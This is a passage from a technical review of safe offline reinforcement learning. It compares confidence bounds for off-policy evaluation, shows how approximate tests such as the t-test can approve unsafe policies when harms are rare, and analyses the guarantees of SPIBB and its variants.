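Since the reward can't be negative, the first two bounds are uninformative. Anderson's inequality depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, but it requires all records to come from a single behaviour policy.

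The second test, on advertising, used a simulator of visitors built from a large company's website data. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, and visitors clicked on about 0.4% of the ads displayed. Over a million simulated episodes each, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. Using only records of the old policy, the method needed 2 million episodes before its 95% lower bound, at 0.077, passed the old policy's average. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so that would be a week or two of traffic. At that point the bound was less than 1% above the old average, although the real improvement was 12%. With 3 million more episodes the bound rose to 0.0803, while Hoeffding's bound never got above −22.

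The policies in this test were simulated, so the true averages were available for comparison. In the thesis, Thomas combined the cut-off with a version of the estimate that weights each reward separately. With this combination, 100,000 episodes were enough to give a bound above the old policy's click rate on a similar advertising problem. The two policies differed from those in the first paper, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the choice of estimate matters as much as the choice of inequality.

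*High Confidence Policy Improvement* uses this bound in its safety test. The search for a candidate favours policies that are likely to pass, which in practice tend to be those whose behaviour the records cover well. Thomas and colleagues also restricted the search to mixtures that follow a new rule with probability α and the old policy with probability 1 − α, and used part of the data to choose α. They did this to stop the search from fitting noise, but it also keeps the weights down. If the old policy picks among four actions at random and α is 0.1, no ratio can exceed 1.3. Over 20 steps, the largest possible weight is then about 190, compared with about a trillion without the restriction.

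On the mountain car, the version with the exact bound never changed the policy with 50 episodes of data. It improved the policy with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search used the mixtures, and found an optimal policy with 5,000. Approximate bounds led to improvements with as few as 50 episodes, but they don't guarantee that the probability of error is at most δ. In a variant that repeats the procedure as data arrive, fewer than 0.6% of the policies declared safe on the mountain car were worse than required, when up to 5% were allowed to be. There were no such errors on the grid or in the advertising simulation, although the advertising results come from only ten trials.

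### Bounds from betting

Later work has mostly tried to get more out of the same records while keeping the guarantee. Much of it concerns contextual bandits, where each episode has only one action. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) uses the empirical Bernstein bound to decide when a search engine should switch to a new ranking policy. Its algorithm switches when the lower bound on the new policy's reward exceeds the upper bound on the current one's. According to the abstract, the method never does worse than the baseline, but the theorem guarantees only that at any given time it avoids a worse policy with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The algorithm also computes the bound on records it has already used to train the new policy, while the proof treats that policy as fixed in advance, so the argument for using held-out data in the safety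 test applies here too.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, replaced the inequality with a game. Imagine a sceptic who doubts that J(θ) is as high as some value v. She starts with a wealth of 1, and after each record her wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ(v − Z),

where Z is the weighted cost and λ is the size of her bet, which she must choose before she sees the record. She also can't bet so much that her wealth could become negative. If J(θ) equals v or more, the game is fair or unfavourable to her, and a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville limits the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. So once it reaches 20, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that J(θ) is below v.

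In the rare-action example, suppose v = 0.05. The largest allowed bet is then 1/(100 − 0.05), and each record without the dangerous action increases her wealth by 0.05%, so it reaches 20 after 5,990 clean records. This is exactly the number of clean episodes needed to show that an event has a rate below 0.0005, the rate of dangerous actions at which the new policy would cost 0.05. Hoeffding's bound would need 6 million records, even if all were clean. The policy in the example actually costs 0.1, so the probability that all 5,990 records would be clean is only about 0.25%.

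Ville's theorem covers every moment of the game at once, so the user may check after each new record and stop when the answer is clear. The 2015 bounds, by contrast, hold for a sample size chosen in advance. In the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues computed a bound after 2 million episodes and again after 5 million, then deployed the policy and computed a third after 6 million. With δ = 0.05 each time, the chance that at least one of three such bounds is wrong could be as high as 15%. Karampatziakis and colleagues propose gated deployment, which replaces the old policy with the new one as soon as the records show that the new one is better. Their full method also bets on the fact that the weights average 1, and it gets its upper bound by replacing the reward r with 1 − r, as in the remedy above.

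The betting method still requires a known maximum weight. For lower bounds on reward, Waudby-Smith and colleagues removed that requirement in 2022 with a different game. The bettor keeps part of her money in cash and puts the rest into a stock that multiplies by X/v, where X is the weighted reward. Her wealth can't go negative, however large X gets, because X is never negative. Ryu, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds*, found a better way to bet, using a mixture of all fixed splits between stock and cash, so there is no cut-off to tune. The width of the resulting bound depends on the standard deviation of the weighted rewards, where earlier bounds depended on the larger average of their squares. Ryu and colleagues call an upper bound for such unbounded variables "nontrivial", so the method has the same asymmetry between lower and upper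 bounds as the cut-off.

The same problem arises in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which deals with experiments on the inner workings of neural networks. The conservative bounds there also include a penalty proportional to the largest weight, and betting reduces this penalty by adapting to the variance in the data.

### Adding a prediction

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the cost of each action and use the records only to correct the prediction. Let q(s, a) be the predicted cost of action a in situation s. The doubly robust estimate for one record is

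the average of q over the actions θ might take in that situation, plus w × (observed cost − predicted cost).

The second term corrects for errors in q on average, so a bad prediction doesn't bias the result, and a good one makes the correction small. In the rare-action example, if q correctly gives the dangerous action a cost of 1 and the safe action a cost of 0, the correction is always 0 and every record gives 0.1. The empirical Bernstein bound then needs about 17,000 records for a margin of 0.05, compared with 59,000 without the prediction. It still needs that many because the bound has to allow for corrections as large as 100, even though none occur. The prediction for each record must come from other data or from earlier records only.

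Thomas and Brunskill's *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* extended a doubly robust estimate for whole episodes and reported mean squared errors orders of magnitude lower than those of existing methods. A guarantee still requires a valid bound around the estimate. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) supplies such bounds for one-step problems, and they remain valid however often the user looks at the data. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) uses them to find the best of several policies. It cuts off large weights, using different estimates for the lower and upper bounds so that each errs in the safe direction.

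### Bounds without weights

None of these methods removes the product of weights in long episodes. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that uses no weights. The method also doesn't require the user to know the behaviour policy, which helps when several people or systems made the recorded decisions.

The method uses the value function Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and then following policy θ, with rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The true Q satisfies the Bellman equation, under which the current value equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation. Any proposed Q can therefore be tested by measuring how far the recorded steps depart from this equation. Squaring the discrepancy at each step would count ordinary randomness as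 error, so the method multiplies the discrepancies from pairs of steps instead. It keeps every function that fits the data within a statistical tolerance and finds the highest and lowest average starting values among them. With high probability, the true Q is one of these functions, so its average starting value, which is the policy's expected reward, lies between those two values.

The relevant range here is the largest possible value of Q, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, this is 100 times the largest reward, whereas the importance weights in the 100-step grid could reach 10⁵⁹. To get this smaller range, the user must choose a class of functions in advance and assume that it contains the true Q. Importance sampling doesn't need this assumption because it relies only on recorded action probabilities. If the true Q lies outside the class, the interval can be wrong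 for far more than a fraction δ of data sets, and more data can narrow it without correcting it.

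## When approximate bounds fail more often than δ

Valid bounds can need so much data that many practical algorithms don't use them. In the rare-action example, where the new policy takes a dangerous action 10% of the time and the old one 0.1% of the time, even the empirical Bernstein bound needs about 59,000 records for a margin of 0.05. Student's t-test gives the same margin with about 11,000. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that for some problems every algorithm with an exact guarantee might need an impractical amount of data.

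The t-test's upper bound is

Z̄ + t·s/√m,

where Z̄ is the average of the m estimates, s is their sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and m. For δ = 0.05 and 500 records, t is about 1.65. The largest possible value b, which makes Hoeffding's margin so wide, doesn't appear. The bound is exact if the individual estimates follow a bell curve. For other data it relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent measurements approaches a bell curve, but the theorem doesn't say how many measurements are enough.

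The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. It draws m records with replacement from the original m, calculates the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The upper bound is the value that 95% of these estimates stay below. The method assumes that the records resemble the source they came from. A refined version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, adjusts for skewed data.

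*High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls a policy that passes the t-test "semi-safe". Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, explain that this is because the estimate may rest on false assumptions. The 2019 paper calls an algorithm that uses such bounds quasi-Seldonian, since the probability of an unsafe result is only approximately limited to δ. Thomas and colleagues ask designers to state their assumptions and to make sure the limit roughly holds on most problems. They also say a designer shouldn't call an algorithm Seldonian "for normally distributed data", because real data are never exactly normal.

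### 500 records without a dangerous action

Suppose we have 500 episodes from the old policy, the threshold on expected cost is d = 0.05, and δ = 0.05. The new policy's true expected cost is 0.1, so a correct test should reject it at least 95% of the time.

The probability that none of the 500 episodes contains the dangerous action is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. In that case every weighted cost is 0, so the average, the sample standard deviation and the t-test's upper bound are all 0, and the policy passes. If at least one episode contains the dangerous action, its weighted cost of 100 raises the average to 0.2 or more and the policy fails. The test therefore approves an unsafe policy for 61% of data sets, although the user asked for at most 5%. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 500 zeros gives only zeros.

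More data reduce the error slowly. The chance of approving this policy falls below 5% at 2,995 records, but the upper bound fails more often than that, because it can be below the true cost of 0.1 and still be above the threshold of 0.05. The bound is below the true cost for about 20% of data sets with 3,000 records and about 8% of those with 30,000.

The general algorithm in the 2019 supplement has the same weakness. Thomas and colleagues suggest scoring an episode −1 if something undesirable happened and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares a lower bound on the new policy's average score with an upper bound on the old policy's. If none of the 500 episodes contains the dangerous action, both bounds are 0. The published pseudocode rejects a policy only if the lower bound is strictly below the upper bound, so it would accept a policy that causes a hundred times as much harm as the old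 one.

### Which side the long tail is on

The same data lead to a different decision if the user rewrites the cost as a reward for safety, as in the remedy for cut-off bounds. Every safe episode then has a weighted reward of about 0.901. If none of the 500 episodes is dangerous, the average is 0.901 and the standard deviation is again 0. The upper bound on the cost is therefore about 1 − 0.901 = 0.099, and the test rejects the policy.

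The difference arises because the weights average 1 over all possible data sets but only 0.901 in these 500 records, which lack the one action with a large weight. Weighting costs treats the missing 0.099 as harmless, while weighting rewards treats it as having the maximum cost. The bound from weighting rewards, 0.099, is still slightly below the true cost of 0.1, so it fails for the same 61% of data sets. But it is off by less than 0.001, so it leads to a bad decision only if the threshold lies in that gap.

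A weighted cost or reward is never negative but is occasionally very large, so its distribution has a long upper tail. A sample that contains none of the rare large values has an average that is too low and a spread that is too small. Both errors lower an upper bound. In a lower bound they partly cancel, because the small spread raises the bound while the low average lowers it. With 500 records, the t-test's 95% upper bound on the weighted cost fails 61% of the time, but its 95% lower bound fails only about 0.2% of the time.

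For larger samples there is a formula for the error. Let γ be the skewness, the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. At δ = 0.05, the t-test's upper bound fails with probability of roughly

0.05 + 0.11·γ/√m,

and for a lower bound the plus sign becomes a minus. The weighted cost in the example has a skewness of about 32. Bringing the error within one percentage point of 5% would take roughly 120,000 records, twice as many as the empirical Bernstein bound needs for a valid margin of 0.05.

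Rewriting cost as reward helps with tails that come from the weights, but not when the harm itself is rare. Suppose a team runs a policy directly for 50 episodes, so there are no weights, and the policy ends in catastrophe 2% of the time. With probability 0.98^50, or 36%, the team sees no catastrophe. The standard deviation is then 0, and the t-test gives an upper bound of 0 whether the outcome is written as cost or reward, so the policy would pass a threshold of d = 0.01. The exact bound for zero failures in 50 episodes is about 5.8%.

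If the unfamiliar action were in fact harmless, the t-test with the reward form would still need about 11,000 records before the policy had an even chance of passing.

### The forms in published algorithms

Most importance-sampling work uses the cautious direction. Cohen and colleagues rescale each episode's total reward to lie between 0 and 1, following Thomas and colleagues' 2015 papers, and compute a lower bound. They note that the weighted rewards often have heavy upper tails, and they choose the t-test because it performs well and needs little computation.

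Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) got overconfident bounds without rescaling in preliminary tests for *Bootstrapping with Models*. In the mountain car problem, the reward is −1 for every step before the car reaches the top, and the policy they evaluated takes about 35 steps. Most importance weights in such a problem are close to zero, which pulls the estimate towards a total of 0. Without rescaling, 0 is the best conceivable result. Rescaling makes 0 the worst result, so the same pull makes the estimate cautious.

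Weighted importance sampling, a popular variant of importance sampling, removes this protection. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which reduces the noise considerably. In the 500 records without a dangerous action, all the weights are 0.901, so dividing by their sum gives an average reward of exactly 1 and an estimated cost of 0, however the user writes the cost.

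| Test on 500 records, none dangerous | Upper bound on cost | Decision at d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| t-test or bootstrap, weighted costs | 0 | approve |
| t-test or bootstrap, weighted rewards | 0.099 | refuse |
| Bootstrap, weights divided by their sum | 0 | approve |
| Hoeffding, weighted rewards cut off at 1 | 0.154 | refuse |

The cause, as Hanna and colleagues describe it, is that weighted importance sampling estimates the old policy's performance when there is only one record, and moves towards the new policy's as records accumulate. They consider this harmless if the user only wants to know whether the new policy beats the old one, because the estimate for a worse policy would still not exceed the old policy's average. But in a particular sample it can. Here the lower bound on the new policy's reward is 1, above the old policy's true average of 0.999, so the worse policy would pass.

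The insulin algorithm used the t-test in the unsafe direction. It put a lower bound on a measure of low blood sugar that is zero or negative, which amounts to an upper bound on its severity. Yet none of the 200 trials produced a harmful calculator. One reason is that the algorithm gave the same weight to every day it used for an alternative, so large weights could not arise. The other is that it split δ among 28 bounds, which limited the error probability of each to 0.18%. With seven days of data for an alternative, that limit requires a margin of more than four and a half standard errors, compared with about 1.9 for a single test at 5%. The wider margin left plenty of room for error in the t-test's approximation.

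### Measured error rates

Experiments that count errors have mostly found that approximate bounds fail at close to their nominal rate. The t-test's error rate stayed below δ in both the hiring simulation and the insulin experiment. Hanna and colleagues tested the bootstrap on two problems, the mountain car and a cliff world where a moving point has to reach a goal without falling. They generated 400 data sets of each size for the first and 100 for the second, computed a 95% lower bound from each, and compared it with the true average from a million simulated runs. The bounds were wrong in about 5% of data sets or fewer, but with only two recorded episodes every method could exceed 5%.

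However, 100 data sets give only a rough estimate of the error rate. Five errors in 100 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 10%. The cliff problem was also a mild test of rare harm, because the old policy was a noisier version of the new one and so probably fell more often. The rare-action example is hard because the new policy takes the dangerous action more often than the old one.

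Hanna and colleagues also tested bootstrap bounds computed by running the new policy in a model fitted to the records. This needed much less data than importance sampling when the model was accurate. When they deliberately fitted the wrong kind of model to the cliff problem, the bound converged to a value that was too low. That error could only make the test reject a better policy, but a wrong model can just as easily make the bound too high, and then more data make the test more confident in a false answer. They derived a limit on this error, but it grows with the largest possible reward and is too loose to subtract from the bound.

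Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, consider strict confidence intervals usually too pessimistic, and they use the normal approximation and vary the strictness of the test. In their mountain car experiment, they scored each candidate policy by its estimated reward minus C standard errors, and took the highest scorer if that score exceeded the old policy's value. For a single candidate, C = 1.645 corresponds to δ = 0.05, C = 1 to about 0.16 and C = 0 to 0.5.

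When most candidates were good, C = 0 gave the best results, because caution only delayed improvement. That experiment didn't test safety, so Jiang and Li repeated it with candidates trained to do as badly as possible. A smaller C made the choices less safe. At equal C and with 5,000 episodes, the doubly robust estimate was at least as safe as plain importance sampling. Neither experiment ties a value of C to an error rate, because the algorithm picked the best of 40 candidates, which came from four ways of splitting the data and ten mixtures with the old policy. Even if the estimates were exactly normally distributed, picking the highest of 40 scores would leave many more chances for a lucky error than a single test does.

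### The defence from medical research

Thomas and colleagues defend approximate bounds by noting that they are still common in the sciences, including high-risk medical research. Hanna and colleagues say the same of the bootstrap and add that it has a well-established record of producing accurate intervals.

The t-test's good record is real, but it comes largely from a different kind of data. In a clinical trial, researchers observe patients who received the treatment. The equivalent here would be to run the new policy for 500 episodes. About 50 of them would contain the dangerous action, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 10²³. The t-test's upper bound would then fall below the true cost between 5% and 6% of the time, which few users would mind. The 61% failure rate occurs only when the data come from another policy and one logged episode in a thousand has to represent a tenth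 of the new policy's behaviour.

Medical statisticians also don't rely on the t-test for rare harms. If 500 operations pass without a major injury, the t-test gives an upper bound of zero on the injury rate, while the rule of three, which Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons, gives 0.6%. Medical practice therefore supports the t-test only for harms that are common in the sample.

The defence is most convincing where no weight is large, as in the insulin experiment and the predictions of students' grades. The user can check this before running any test, because the action probabilities of both policies are known and show how many records should contain each action that the new policy favours. In the example the expected number is half a record, which is too few for any approximation.

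### δ as a setting to tune

When the bound is only approximate, it is tempting to tune δ for performance like any other setting. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, compared their own method with several others, including the importance-sampling approach of *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. In a small grid world, they generated 100,000 data sets, trained a policy on each with every method, and measured the average result and the average over the worst 1% of runs. They tried a range of values for each competing method's setting and reported the best, which for importance sampling was δ = 0.9.

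Taken literally, δ = 0.9 allows the algorithm to return an unsafe policy for nine data sets out of ten. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at δ = 0.9 is less than a fifth of the margin at 0.05. With a t-test, the margin is negative. The "lower bound" on the reward is about 1.3 standard errors above the estimate, so a policy can pass even when its estimated reward is below the required level.

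Laroche and colleagues had a fair reason for this, since they wanted to compare each method at its best. They treated two other competitors similarly, reporting the performance of those methods' policies even though the safety test the methods depend on failed every time. The comparison of average performance is therefore generous to the competitors, but it doesn't test their guarantees. The δ of 0.9 reflects how cautious importance sampling is on this problem more than the risk anyone would accept.

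A user with one real data set can't search for the best δ over 100,000 simulated data sets, but could still raise δ until the candidate passes, say from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.2. The bound loosens as δ increases, so a candidate that passes at any of these values also passes at 0.2. A user prepared to raise δ to 0.2 is therefore running a test with δ = 0.2, even if the candidate passes at 0.05.

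## Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping

The method that Laroche and colleagues put forward in that comparison uses no importance weights. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, or SPIBB, changes the baseline only where the records hold enough evidence about what a change would do. (The name has nothing to do with the bootstrap that resamples records. Here it means that the new policy falls back on the baseline.)

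### Copying the baseline where records are few

SPIBB is for problems with a finite number of states and actions, such as moving in four directions on a grid. The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data and what happened next. If 30 of 40 recorded attempts to move right from a square reached the next square, the estimated probability of getting there is 0.75. These estimates and the average reward for each pair form a model of the environment, and a computer can calculate any policy's expected reward in that model.

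Laroche and colleagues found that choosing the best policy in the model is unreliable. A baseline takes some actions very rarely, so even a large data set may contain only one or two records of a state-action pair. If those tries happened to go well, the action looks like a sure success in the model, and the optimised policy will choose it.

SPIBB prevents this with a minimum count, N. If a pair occurs fewer than N times in the data, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the baseline does. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with a state that has four actions:

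| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the best estimate but too few records, so its probability stays at 0.2. The relaxed version may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it.

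If no pair reaches N, the algorithm returns the baseline. SPIBB decides pair by pair whether to keep the baseline, so it needs neither a safety test nor a separate No Solution Found answer. It does need the baseline's action probabilities, and the proof assumes the baseline collected the data.

### The theorem and its tolerance

The theorem is about expected reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward is at least the baseline's minus a tolerance ζ, where

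ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) ) − estimated gain.

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible expected total reward. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline, calculated in the model. In terms of cost, the theorem gives J(θ) ≤ J(baseline) + ζ, so the threshold d is the baseline's expected cost plus ζ.

The 1 − δ covers errors in the estimated model. Take the estimated next-state probabilities for a pair with at least N records and add up their absolute errors. For at least a share 1 − δ of data sets, this total is at most

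e = √( (2/N) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

for all such pairs at once. Episode-level chance, such as a random slip to a neighbouring square, is already averaged out in the two expected rewards. The new policy could have more disastrous episodes than the baseline and still satisfy the theorem, as long as its average held up.

The rest of the proof involves no chance. Where the new policy copies the baseline, the data already show how it behaves, so Laroche and colleagues treat each such stretch as a single step and count only the well-recorded pairs as decisions. An error of e at each decision changes the expected reward of any allowed policy by at most 2eV/(1 − γ), where 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective length of an episode. Comparing two policies doubles this bound to 4eV/(1 − γ). The new policy is the best allowed policy in the model, and the baseline is itself allowed, so the estimated gain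 can't be negative. If the estimated gain is larger than the error term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

Because the error bound covers the whole model, it holds for every allowed policy. SPIBB can therefore choose and certify a policy with the same data, whereas the Seldonian safety test needs held-out data. The drawback is a factor of 2^S in the logarithm, because the bound has to hold for every possible set of next states. However, ζ grows only in proportion to the effective episode length (for a fixed V), while importance weights can grow exponentially with it.

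### 33 million visits per pair

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, rearranged the formula to show how many records a given tolerance needs. They left out the estimated gain, since nobody knows it before the algorithm has run:

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ).

With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, the fraction is 1.28 million and the logarithm is 25.6, so N is about 33 million. The data set must contain that many records of each state-action pair where the new policy can differ from the baseline. For all 100 pairs to qualify, the data set needs at least 3.3 billion steps, and in practice far more because the baseline takes some actions rarely.

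The number is so large because 4V/(1 − γ) is 80 here. A tolerance of 0.1 on the expected reward then requires e to be 0.1/80, or 0.00125. The choice of δ hardly matters, since lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001 raises N only to about 38 million. Halving the tolerance quadruples N.

Laroche and colleagues used values of N between 5 and 100 in their experiments on a grid with 25 states and 4 actions, as in the example. With N = 10, the error term is about 181. An episode earns at most 1 and the baseline averages 0.4, so no policy could fall short of the baseline by more than 0.4. The tolerance is the error term minus an estimated gain of at most 1, so it is at least about 180 and excludes no policy. Even a tolerance of 0.4 would take about 2 million records per state-action pair.

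Laroche and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier theorem by Petrik and colleagues, which needs enough records of every state-action pair and gives only a trivial bound in all their experiments. They argue that SPIBB avoids this problem because the user chooses N. The user can make N large enough for a nontrivial bound, but with any realistic data set that would leave the baseline unchanged everywhere. At the values of N that produced improvements, the experiments are the only evidence of safety.

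### The average over the worst runs

For those experiments, Laroche and colleagues report the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 1% and 10%, computed across runs. Each run has its own data set, and its score is the expected reward of the policy trained on that data. The 1% CVaR is the average score of the 1,000 lowest-scoring runs out of 100,000. This is easy to misread because in finance, and in much work on safe reinforcement learning, CVaR refers to the worst outcomes of a single strategy.

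The measure therefore describes unlucky training data, not unlucky episodes. If a policy ends in disaster once in a hundred episodes, those disasters lower its expected reward slightly, but as long as the average is still high, the policy is never among the worst 1% of policies.

The average over the worst 1% of runs is a good measure for judging a data-level guarantee. If it is no lower than the baseline, then fewer than 1% of the data sets led to a policy worse than the baseline, since otherwise all of the worst 1% would be below the baseline. It also reflects how bad the failures are, which δ does not.

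On the grid, the policy optimised without restrictions in the model beat the baseline on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, at times even with very large data sets. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs stayed at or above the baseline, except for slight losses when N was low and the data set had only 10 episodes. The relaxed version did better still, although Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for it. When they collected the data with a random policy instead of the baseline, both versions had some losses when N was 10 or less and the data set had at most 20 episodes.

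A second experiment redraws the environment and the baseline in every run, so the worst 1% of runs can result from unlucky data, a difficult environment, or both. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst runs. Laroche and colleagues write that the theorem predicts the small loss that remained, because it guarantees only that the new policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline. At N = 10, though, the theorem allows a loss of any size.

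The third task is steering a simulated helicopter with a neural network. Its states are continuous, so the algorithm replaces counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain, and the theorem doesn't apply. There were 20 data sets with 15 training runs on each. The worst 10% of these 300 runs could come from as few as two data sets. The policies' scores also came from test flights of limited length, so part of the measured tail is noise in the evaluation. SPIBB outperformed the baseline on average with any N from 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of runs with N from 8 upwards.

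*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) compared nine algorithms over 10,000 runs on each of two problems. Algorithms that lower the estimated value of rarely recorded actions had the best average results. Those that restrict the policy, as SPIBB does, did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. Among the restricting algorithms, the original SPIBB and its relaxed version were the weakest on both problems, and softer variants were the best.

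### The soft version and its failed proof

With N = 10, SPIBB can't change the probability of an action with nine records, but it can freely change that of an action with ten. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced this threshold with a budget for each state. The algorithm multiplies the change in each action's probability by that action's estimation error, and the sum over all actions must not exceed ε. The new policy can move a lot of probability between well-recorded actions, or a little towards a poorly recorded one.

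Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems. One applies only to policies whose estimated performance is at least as good as the baseline's in every state. They considered that condition too conservative, so their algorithms relied on the other theorem, which replaces it with an assumption about the environment. Roughly, uncertainty must not grow too quickly from one step to the next. The estimation error of the next state-action pair must on average be at most κ times that of the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ.

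Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption fails in a very simple environment, where the only action in the starting state leads with equal probability to one of n final states. Suppose n = 2 and the data contain 1,000 visits to the starting state, so each final state has about 500. Estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, so the errors at the final states are about 1.41 times the error at the start. With γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of less than about 1.05. More data don't change the ratio.

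The assumption also failed outside the counterexample. Scholl and colleagues tested it in the randomly generated environments from the original experiments and, for discount factors above 0.6, found no baseline and data set that satisfied it for every pair.

The algorithm's safety proof turned out to contain an error, but nobody showed that the algorithm was dangerous. It did better than the original SPIBB in the worst 1% of runs on both of Scholl and colleagues' problems. For those runs, they had tuned the settings for performance and arrived at δ = 1, which corresponds to no confidence at all. Two other publications had repeated the claim that the algorithm was provably safe before the error was found.

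To repair it, Scholl and colleagues went back to the theorem for policies that do at least as well as the baseline in every state. This theorem had a gap too. Nadjahi and colleagues had used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of values calculated from the model, but the inequality applies to averages of independent measurements, and a value calculated from a model isn't one. The repaired version estimates the value of a pair by averaging the total rewards that followed each recorded visit. The new policy has to match the baseline on these averages in every state and also stay within its budget. The result is

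Pr_D( in every state, expected reward of the new policy ≥ baseline's − εG/(1 − γ) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where G is the largest total reward, in absolute value, that can follow any step. The subscript D is in the original, and Scholl and colleagues explain that the data set is the random quantity. The theorem also requires the total rewards averaged for each pair to be independent. That is hard to arrange with one long record, because totals that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards.

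Scholl and colleagues tested the repaired guarantee on the Wet Chicken problem, in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall and has to start again if it goes over. The problem has 25 states and 5 actions. Total rewards lie between 0 and 80, and the baseline averages 29.5. They set ε so that the theorem guaranteed at least 21.5, which is 8 below the baseline. With a million recorded steps, the average over the worst 1% of runs was 32.1. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein bound raised this to 35.4. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, which they took as a sign that the bound might be too loose.

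They left the original SPIBB out of this test because it would have needed nearly 2 million records per pair even for a tolerance of 8. They print 1,832,114, which is the value for δ = 0.95. The formula gives about 2.07 million at the intended δ = 0.05.

A third method, DUIPI, did much better with large data sets. It estimates the variance of each pair's value and assumes the values are normally distributed. With 500,000 steps, its bound was 37.2 and its worst 1% averaged 37.7. However, its confidence level is approximate, and the experiment covers one environment with 25 states.

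### When nobody knows the baseline's probabilities

SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities, so somebody has to know them. If doctors or call-centre staff made the recorded decisions, nobody does. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the same records, as the share of visits to a state in which people took each action. They prove a guarantee against the true baseline with two extra terms. The allowed error probability rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where the user chooses δ′, and the tolerance rises by

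(2R / (1 − γ)) · √( (3·S·A + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2m) ),

where R is the largest reward for a single step and m is the number of recorded episodes.

No setting of the algorithm reduces this extra tolerance. Simão and colleagues point out that if one did, a user could take an empty data set, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a safe improvement on that policy. The extra tolerance depends on the number of episodes rather than the number of steps, because the steps within an episode all depend on how it began. In the example with 25 states and 4 actions, with R = 1 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping the extra tolerance to 0.1 requires about 25 million episodes, and the total error probability is then 0.1.

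The proof is least secure where it applies the guarantee for a known baseline to an estimated one. That guarantee covers a policy fixed before the data were drawn, but the estimated baseline depends on the data. Simão and colleagues argue, without a calculation, that the estimate is a policy that could have produced the data, and that its dependence on the data only makes it fit better.

Their helicopter experiment directly measures something close to δ by checking, for each of 1,000 data sets, whether the new policy beat the true baseline's average performance.

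| Algorithm and baseline | 3,000 recorded steps | 10,000 recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a neural network | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| Soft version, true baseline | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft version, baseline estimated by a neural network | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With 3,000 steps and an estimated baseline, SPIBB returned a policy worse than the true baseline for about 42% of data sets. Most of these policies were not drastically worse. The true baseline scored 2.27 on average, and SPIBB's score at the lowest tenth of data sets was 1.86, against −1 for standard deep reinforcement learning. The values of N were between 1 and 3, so no theorem guaranteed anything better. The shares are also slightly noisy because the evaluation flights vary, and even the true baseline scored above its own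 average in only 49.9% of tests.

### Bounds that need fewer records

The factor 2^S inside the logarithm makes N grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft and colleagues removed it by rewriting the environment. If an action can lead to five states, for example, they replace that step with a chain of yes-or-no steps that check whether the system went to the first state, then, if not, whether it went to the second, and so on. Each policy has the same expected reward in both environments, but each step in the rewritten one has only two outcomes. The logarithm then contains 8·S²·A² in place of 2·S·A·2^S. The rewriting appears only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

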